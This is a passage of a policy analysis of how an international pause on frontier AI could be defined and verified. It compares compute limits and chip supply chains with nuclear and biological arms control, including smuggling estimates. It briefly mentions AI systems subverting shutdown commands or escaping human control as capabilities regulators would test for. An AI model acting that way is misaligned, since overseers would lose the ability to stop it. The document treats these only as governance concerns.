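A cap on training compute would miss a dangerous model trained with less than the limit, which becomes more likely as methods improve. It also wouldn't stop owners from making existing models more capable by giving them better tools or more time to work on each problem. Drafters have to decide whether a company that trains an existing model further must count the original training too, as California's law requires. Without such a rule, a developer could report one large training run as several small ones.

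A treaty could also limit buildings. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an American proposal to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Its definition of these includes any facility that draws more than 20 megawatts at its peak and has either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Officials could check these features from outside more easily than they could count computing operations. But the definition could also cover a supercomputer for climate research, and existing data centres could keep training new models.

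### A drug company's biology model

Suppose a drug company trains a model on protein and DNA sequences to help find new antibody treatments. It uses 2,000 of the same chips at 40 per cent of their top speed for 20 days, which comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under a ban based on purpose, the company is not in breach. The model might also be able to suggest toxic molecules, but that does not make it a weapon, just as the bacteria in an anthrax vaccine plant are not weapons. If someone accused the company of secretly working for a weapons programme, the evidence would be its contracts and internal messages, the list of people with access to the model, and what the company later made in the laboratory.

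The four indicators that Bijl and colleagues designed for laboratories would help here too. An assessor could ask whether the treatments required training on viruses that infect humans, whether a safety committee had approved this, whether anyone had written a risk assessment, and whether outsiders could audit the work. Good answers would make an innocent purpose more likely without proving it, while bad answers might only mean the company was careless.

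A ban on autonomous weapons would not apply, and the design documents would be enough to show this. The company would also comply with a ban on superintelligence. The model may predict how a protein folds better than any person, but it cannot plan a project or write a letter, and a short set of tests outside biology would confirm this. Checking would be harder if the company had started with a general frontier model and trained it further on biological data, because testers would then have to examine everything the general model could do.

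Under a compute limit, the answer depends on where the limit is set. The company has broken the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, unless it qualifies for an exception, but it is far below the European and American thresholds. It would have had to report to the government under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Inspectors could establish the total from purchase records, electricity use and computer logs, without knowing why the company wanted the model.

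If the company had stopped after 14 days, the total would have been just under 10²⁴, and the run would have been legal with approval. The model would probably have been almost as useful, and almost as dangerous if misused. If the company asked for an exception instead, officials would have to decide whether its model was both narrow and safe. The model is certainly narrow, but its safety depends on what people will do with it, so officials would again have to judge its purpose.

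### Whether superintelligence is too ill-defined to ban

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the effects of AI, replied to Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that no "black line test" separates superintelligent systems from current ones, and that there is no way to tell which research leads towards superintelligence. He rejects large data centres as evidence, since they can just as well stream films or process shopping orders. In his view, intelligence is a loose name for many skills, and comparing machines with people is pointless. He concludes that a ban could work only by stopping all related research and withdrawing the most advanced models from sale.

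Supporters of a ban can reply that the BWC has no black line test either. It forbids agents without a peaceful justification, leaves members to work out what that means, and has stayed in force for half a century. Kaplan himself wants experts to test and approve "at least the more powerful" AI systems, which someone would also have to define.

The reply shows that governments will sign a ban based on a general standard, but not that they can enforce one, and the BWC's enforcement record is poor. Superintelligence is also harder to ban than biological weapons because there is no agreed example of a superintelligent system. Everyone agrees that a bomb full of anthrax is a biological weapon, which gives diplomats a clear case to reason from when they argue about insects.

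A scientist who grows anthrax for a weapon knows the purpose from the start, but an AI developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training it, when the violation has already happened. By then it may be too late for a court to help, if the fears about superintelligence are right. It also seems harsh to imprison someone for a result nobody could predict.

A ban on trying to build superintelligence would avoid some of this, because the offence would again depend on purpose. Companies have been surprisingly open about their aims. Miotti quotes Sam Altman saying that OpenAI is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". But once such statements became evidence of a crime, companies would stop making them and describe the same work as general AI research.

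Legislators could also name specific abilities. The new agency under the Sanders and Casar bill would look for dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Testers can try to measure these without defining intelligence. Like the chemical schedules, such a list would need regular additions, and 27 months would be a very long time to wait for one in AI.

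The most workable treaty would probably copy the structure of the chemical weapons treaty, with a general ban on superintelligence and a compute limit to make it enforceable. The limit would have to stop developers well before they reached superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a limit that a large cluster exceeds in three days, and would also restrict research on better training methods. Much of Kaplan's point therefore stands, since their ban would stop a great deal of work that might never have led to superintelligence. They would, however, leave existing models in use, and they think avoiding extinction justifies the lost research. Kaplan considers that danger a fantasy, so he would see almost no loss of research as justified.

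## Distinguishability and integration: why some dual-use technologies can be inspected

Members of a treaty on a dual-use technology need a way to tell whether the others are complying. They can let inspectors in, but inspectors looking for a banned weapon will also see other things that a rival may find useful. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this problem is manageable for some technologies and close to hopeless for others, including AI. Their theory builds on earlier work about why states so rarely agree to limit their arms.

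### What inspectors learn

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons, but they rarely do. A state could prove its good faith by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse such inspections because the rival would learn too much. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage it would want to exploit.

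Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Slightly simplified, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is what the agreement saves the two sides together. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is the expected gain.

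Suppose an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and costs 1 unit, the agreement saves 5 units, and the discount is small enough to ignore. If G is 15 units, the watching state needs a 25 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If G is 20, it needs a 50 per cent chance, and if G is 30, detection has to be certain.

Access must also be limited, because the more inspectors see, the better the watching state would do in a war or an arms race. With enough access, it would gain more by attacking or building weapons than by keeping the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of access deters cheating without giving the watching state a reason to break the agreement.

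The model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. With perfect monitoring, each state would know at once if the other tried to cheat, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. But this assumes that it could respond as quickly under the agreement as without one, which might not be true of a country whose AI developers had stopped training new models for several years.

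Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors who investigated one would learn about the other. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

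Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see, so nobody needed inspectors.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

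### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off severe. Their answer depends on two properties. One is distinguishability, how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which they judge by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. A microbe looks the same whether its owner wants a vaccine or a weapon.
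- Development pathways. Military and civilian versions may need different equipment and methods, or the same ones until a late stage.
- Deployment patterns. In the 1970s, Soviet and American missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian space rockets stood above ground at launch centres.
- Conversion speed. If a civilian factory needs a year to switch to weapons, other countries have a year in which to notice.

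When distinguishability is low, satellites and spies are not enough to detect violations, so other states will want inspectors on the ground. Vaynman and Volpe call this a detection problem.

The other property, integration, is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. It is measured by the technology's range of uses and marginal cost, since cheap technologies spread further. High integration causes a disclosure problem. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones could also learn the weak points of other military drones, how many drones the country could build in a war, and how a company designs its power systems. In this theory, governments worry most about revealing military secrets, then commercial ones.

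The two properties give four categories. The last two columns of this table show how each category fared when the authors tested the theory.

| Category | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | What the theory predicts | Episodes | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | Yes | Low | The technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement | 2 | 2 strong |
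| Detection constraint | No | Low | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | High | Some agreements, checked by spies and satellites or by restricted inspections | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | No | High | Hardly any agreements | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

### The test on 24 technologies

*Dual Use Deception* covers 24 weapons and weapon platforms, from firearms to cyber weapons. It rates each one high or low on distinguishability, and separately on military and civilian integration. It then compares these ratings with what happened when states tried to negotiate limits, using the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and histories of failed talks. It counts five technologies twice because they changed category over time, which gives 29 episodes.

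None of the 29 counts against the theory, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the same researchers chose the ratings and judged whether each outcome fitted. The predictions for the detection constraint are also loose, since a treaty with inspectors (nuclear technology), a treaty without them (early biological weapons) and a failure to agree (early rockets) all count as strong support. Motor vehicles count as strong support in the dead zone because no agreement exists, but states may have seen no reason to give them up. The researchers' summary records that states considered agreements on cyber weapons and drones, but not on motor vehicles.

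In three of the five neutral episodes, the winners of a war imposed limits on the losers. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to decide which German machinery was for military use. Germany had 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and civilian goods, and one firm produced artillery under the cover of railway work. Germany had to accept surprise visits because it had lost the war. No state with a leading AI industry is likely to accept inspectors on those terms.

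The evidence for the disclosure constraint is more useful because it shows how states adapted their agreements to it. They limited aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles, but usually restricted inspectors to particular ports, zones or times.

### Nuclear technology: hard to distinguish but easy to isolate

Civilian and weapons uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish on all four attributes, since both kinds of programme can use the same plants until a late stage. An American official wrote in 1967 that other countries could often find nuclear facilities on their own, but usually needed inspections to work out what went on inside.

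States accepted nuclear inspectors because the inspections exposed little outside the nuclear programme. Nuclear plants tend to be separate from other industry for safety and security, so a complete tour of a country's reactors reveals almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the civilian nuclear programme. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

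The same trade-off arises when inspectors seek access to military sites. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Visits to those bases could have revealed targets for the United States to strike in a future war.

### Biotechnology before and after 1953

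Biological weapons have always been hard to distinguish from medical research, but biotechnology had few military or economic uses in the early twentieth century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 avoided the detection problem by banning only the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than research. It had no inspectors, and states could still make the weapons and keep them for retaliation.

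Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. Genetic engineering later spread through medicine and agriculture. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, and by 2000 there were more than 125. Biological weapons stayed in small, specialised programmes, but inspectors looking for them would have to visit companies with valuable secrets. Under their theory, biotechnology after 1953 therefore falls in the dead zone.

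The BWC opened for signature in 1972 anyway. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. They add that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions. They count the case as moderate support for their argument, because the treaty had no provision for verification.

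The dates don't fit this explanation well. According to the paper, the number of uses began to grow rapidly only in 1973, when a technique for genetically modifying living organisms became available. Negotiators had finished the BWC by then. They may have foreseen some of the growth, but the treaty's lack of inspectors probably had more to do with Soviet secrecy, which the paper also mentions, and American indifference. Industrial secrets better explain why later talks on adding inspections failed.

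### Rockets in 1964 and in the 1970s

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused.

A few years later, missiles and space rockets looked different. Missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites surrounded by equipment. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

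Coe and Vaynman had earlier credited the same success to better satellites. The later work, which Jane Vaynman also co-wrote, argues that the rockets themselves had changed, regardless of any improvement in the cameras. The 1971 estimate supports this, since its conclusion was based on the design of the rockets and their launch sites. But satellites still had to photograph those sites, so both changes probably mattered.

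Early satellites had a few simple purposes that intelligence agencies could identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the 1980s, armies and businesses both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons ended without a treaty, and during them the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A 1984 report by the Reagan administration concluded that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

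### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

Chemicals are the hardest case for the theory. They get the same ratings as modern biotechnology in the paper's ratings, with low distinguishability, few military uses for the weapons, and civilian uses throughout the economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into commercial plants, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

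Vaynman and Volpe reply that biotechnology companies had more to lose from inspections than chemical companies did. Governments already regulated chemical plants closely because of the danger to workers and neighbours, so chemical companies were used to official visits and long reports. Much of their technology was also old and well known by the 1990s, so a competitor could learn little of value from watching it. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries that would be valuable to rivals, and they lobbied hard against inspections.

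Military commanders saw benefits in chemical inspections and few risks, because special units handled the weapons separately from other arms. But some secret military plants used chemicals for other purposes, and negotiators protected these plants through "managed access". Under this arrangement, inspectors can ask to enter any site, but the host may lock papers in a safe or cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped write the procedures that protected their own secrets.

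This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the test. The paper places chemicals under the detection constraint because military concerns mattered more, and biotechnology in the dead zone because commercial concerns did. That judgement came from studying the negotiations whose outcome the paper was meant to explain. Someone who had only the ratings in 1980 could not have predicted which industry would let inspectors in. Access seems to depend on how many valuable secrets an inspector would see, and a widely used technology may have few left.

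On this measure, AI is closer to biotechnology than to chemicals. Its methods are new, they change quickly, and companies guard them. A leaked training method could also undermine a pause directly, by helping a cheater do more with the same compute. But a chemical inspector has to examine what a plant makes, while someone checking a compute limit may not need to see the model.

### AI in the dead zone

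Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". An AI system for choosing targets may look like one for sorting photographs, and any evidence of its purpose is likely to be inside the software, so inspectors would need access to it. But armed forces and companies are adopting AI for many purposes, and the same access could reveal how other weapons and products work, so Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

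One proposal is for governments to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A treaty could, for example, forbid AI-run cyberattacks on hospitals. A violation would leave evidence at the hospital, so nobody would have to inspect the attacker's computers, although investigators would still have to identify the attacker. The Geneva Protocol similarly banned the use of gas but not its stockpiling.

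Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could respond only after the damage was done, but they think this may be tolerable. It probably is for many military uses of AI. But like a ban on AI weapons, a rule about behaviour would do little about systems that escape human control, because no government can promise how they will behave. If the first violation were a catastrophe, there might also be nobody able to respond.

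The forecast about AI goes beyond the evidence in the dataset, which covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It leaves out components, production equipment and technologies that improve other weapons. AI mostly belongs in this last group, and the paper itself calls it an "enabling technology". The paper briefly rates some of the excluded technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which it finds hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits either, but the paper does not count such cases as evidence, because states had little to gain from mutual limits and had never seriously considered any. Similarly, the absence of a treaty on electricity mostly shows that nobody wanted one, not that one would be impossible to verify.

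The BWC shows that states may sign a treaty in the dead zone if they care little about the weapon, so the theory is better at predicting whether a treaty will have inspectors than whether it will exist. An unverified treaty on AI may therefore be possible, but governments care much more about AI than the United States cared about biological weapons in 1972, so they would be less willing to trust each other to comply without inspections.

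### A pause on civilian and military training alike

The theory is about separating military from civilian use, but a pause on large training runs would stop both. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to work out whether a factory was making lorries for farmers or for an army, and spies might have been able to check the ban without inspectors. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous, and their model does not cover bans of this kind.

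A pause would involve the same trade-off, since a compute limit applies whatever a model is for. Companies would lose the commercial value of the models they could not build. That loss is much smaller than the loss from giving up motor vehicles if existing AI models stay in use, but inspectors would then have to distinguish a data centre that is running old models from one that is training a new one.

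### Whether a training cluster is easier to inspect than a model

A finished AI model is a file, so inspectors cannot weigh it or photograph it from space. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable method for showing in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

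The cluster of chips that trains a frontier model is much easier to find because it is large and needs a lot of electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes to oversee large-scale computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller users could be left alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could account for advanced chips as they do for uranium.

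Outsiders who find a data center still cannot tell what its chips are doing. The American official described the same problem in 1967, when he said that outsiders could locate a nuclear plant but had to go inside to learn what it was for. The owner of a cluster can also switch it to another use quickly, because only the program has to change. Nuclear inspectors have never had to examine source code, and they can work without seeing much of the valuable research. It is unclear whether AI inspectors could do the same, or whether there would be few enough sites to make inspections affordable.

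Integration is the larger obstacle. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so a monitor who wanted only to check a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Nuclear inspections avoided this problem because reactors were separate from other facilities.

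Governments could try to create the same separation for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring would reveal less about them. Rockets became easier to inspect within about a decade, as missiles and space launches moved to different places, although neither superpower had moved them for that purpose. With AI, governments would have to require the separation and pay for some duplicate facilities.

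Vaynman and Volpe are probably right about finished military AI systems. Large training clusters seem closer to nuclear plants, provided that they do not also house military secrets, because outsiders can find them but need access to learn what they are used for. Private companies build nearly all of these clusters, which should help, because Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that inspecting a civilian firm in an open society threatens national security less than inspecting a weapons factory or a military base. This advantage will shrink as armed forces come to rely on the same clusters, so it would be easier to separate military and civilian sites now than in a few years.

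## Scarce inputs: fissile material, pathogens and AI chips

Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and few plants in the world can make either. The plants' owners can refuse to sell, and inspectors can concentrate on the places that handle the material. Both materials are therefore excludable inputs, and governments that control them can slow the spread of nuclear weapons without guessing anyone's intentions.

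Knowledge is much harder to withhold than fissile material, but this has mattered less for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that information about bomb design has often not been enough to produce a weapon.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The 440 kg of Iranian uranium that inspectors could not verify in 2026 was about 60 per cent uranium-235, so it came to more than ten significant quantities.

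The IAEA's significant quantities are planning figures, and a bomb may need less material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded.

To find out whether anything is missing, the operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and measures the stock at regular intervals. Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements. The basic calculation is:

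material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but the operator measures 519 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.3 per cent at this kind of factory, or roughly 1.6 kg here, so the gap is no cause for alarm.

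Accounting is easiest where the material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, because the count should match the records exactly. It is hardest at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, where the expected error is 1 per cent. If such a plant handled 1,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, a normal error would be 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and samples from the surroundings. They visit more often where a country could quickly use the material for a weapon. The IAEA estimates that pure metal could become bomb components within about ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months.

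### Why governments cannot ration pathogens

The same accounts would be of little use for monitoring anthrax. Bacteria reproduce, so a laboratory with a few cells can have billions the next day, and the size of its stock is almost no guide to how much someone else could grow. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature. Anthrax bacteria, for example, live in soil and infect livestock on several continents. The equipment is just as hard to withhold because fermenters are sold worldwide.

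Smallpox is the closest thing in biology to enriched uranium. The disease no longer occurs in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. But its genome is public, so this scarcity will matter less as it becomes easier to make long stretches of DNA.

Even so, few groups have managed to produce an effective biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the main obstacles are hands-on skill and organisation. Much laboratory skill is tacit, which means people learn it through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write it down. A weapons team also has to stay together and share what it learns, which secrecy and bad management make difficult. The Soviet Union had thousands of scientists and written instructions, but still took years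 to get anthrax production working at a new site. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious group with trained scientists, released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 without causing any known illness.

Skill is a barrier, but inspectors cannot count it and no supplier controls it. AI models may also lower this barrier by guiding beginners through each step and teaching them some of what people used to learn from colleagues, although Hong et al. found no clear sign of this in their laboratory trial.

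Governments do control some materials. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 and now includes more than 40 governments, coordinates export licences for listed pathogens, toxins, chemical ingredients and equipment such as larger fermenters. Its members can slow suspicious purchases and make them more visible, but they have no power over sales by countries outside the group, such as China.

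Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse customers. Their screening is voluntary and incomplete, but it is probably the best chokepoint in biology. It will weaken if laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site, because fewer orders will go through these companies.

### The AI chip supply chain

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea are among the few companies that make the memory. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to Sastry and colleagues, these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

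TSMC made about 90 per cent of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data. The briefing put Nvidia's share of discrete graphics processors at about 92 per cent. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing because it leaves out the specialised chips that Google designs for itself.

The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI chips* (2026) that Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million "H100-equivalents" of those chips in the third quarter of 2026. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 6 million a quarter. Chip design is therefore less concentrated than it was, but TSMC makes processors for both Nvidia and Google.

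By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of governments that coordinate nuclear exports, tries to control. Sastry and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that chips may in some ways be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself.

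The United States has used this position to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relies on a few allies because larger export-control groups move slowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists.

American policy has also wavered. A chokepoint limits a technology's spread only while suppliers are willing to lose sales, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip related to the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A few months later the shipments had stalled, and the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei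 could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a US Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the supply chain was too complicated to track and that the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

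Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on court cases and press investigations of chips that went missing outside China, with one of about 700,000, based on the number of dealers inside China and the size of their sales.

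It is encouraging that the two estimates agree, but the first depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, which the researchers based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records provide some separate support. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

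The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, resembles a discrepancy in nuclear inspectors' accounts. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Chips, like fuel assemblies, are counted as separate items, so measurement error can't explain the difference. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. He also said that Megaspeed had kept Nvidia from looking into all the boxes, after which Nvidia stopped selling to it. An IAEA inspector who was refused access could have reported the refusal to the agency's board.

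Chips are easier to count than uranium but harder to find at a border, because they give off no radiation. A chip equivalent of the significant quantity helps show how much smuggling matters. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, enough to reach the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would be enough for more than 20 clusters of that size. Dealers sold many of them in small lots, so buyers may never have brought them together. But only about 290 chips could reach the stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose in the same 100 days. Smuggling on this scale may be tolerable if the goal is to keep the United States ahead of China, but it would defeat a strict worldwide cap.

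Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that this worries lawmakers. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented chips, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total available computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world total, and attributes most of it to domestic companies and remote access. Rented chips should be the easiest source to cut off, since the owner keeps the chips and can end a customer's access at any time. To enforce a pause, the host country would have to require the owner to do so.

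China's own chips will take longer to become a problem. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main shortage is fast memory. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's manufacturer also cannot buy ASML's best machines, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese equivalents will be ready before 2030.

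But export controls also create a protected market for Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Even at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, Huawei's chips for 2026 would fill about 30 clusters of the size described above, at least on paper, so a Chinese government that wanted to leave a pause would not need to import anything.

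### Copied weights and distillation

Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Someone who obtains the weights through theft, a leak or the developer's own release can therefore avoid the chip bottleneck almost entirely.

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, partly to attract users who will later pay for cloud and support services, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in December that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best model available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Users can therefore expect to download something comparable to today's best public models within a year, unless developers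 stop publishing their weights.

Published weights also remove the need for the developers' skill, a kind of obstacle that still protects against biological weapons. A stolen laboratory protocol leaves out much of what its writers know how to do, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can use them without understanding how the developers trained the model, because the weights contain the results of that skill.

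Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It does not require the stronger model's weights, so even a company that guards its weights can lose some of its lead by selling access to the model. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

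During a pause, distillation would help weaker developers catch up with the best existing models. Distillation alone would probably not take them much further, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

### Whether AI has a counterpart to uranium

Horowitz and Kahn argue in their AI Frontiers article that the nuclear model does not carry over to AI chips. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which works only if outsiders cannot get the materials elsewhere. They think chips do not meet this condition because smugglers already move them past tight controls and Chinese companies have every incentive to learn to make them.

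They add that better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and that adding more chips may stop producing breakthroughs. Export controls therefore delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. If downloadable models are good enough for most businesses and armies, governments will have little reason to stockpile chips, and controlling chips will have little effect on how anyone uses AI.

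Sastry and colleagues reply, in effect, that chips can be useful for governance without being a perfect match for uranium. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, only one person can use a chip's capacity at a time, and few companies can make them. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these advantages because people can copy them at almost no cost. In their comparison, a chip is closer to an enrichment centrifuge than to uranium because it processes something else, and the trained model is the enriched product.

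| | How a holder gets more | What inspectors can count | Who can refuse to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Reactors, reprocessing and enrichment plants | Kilograms | A few governments and companies |
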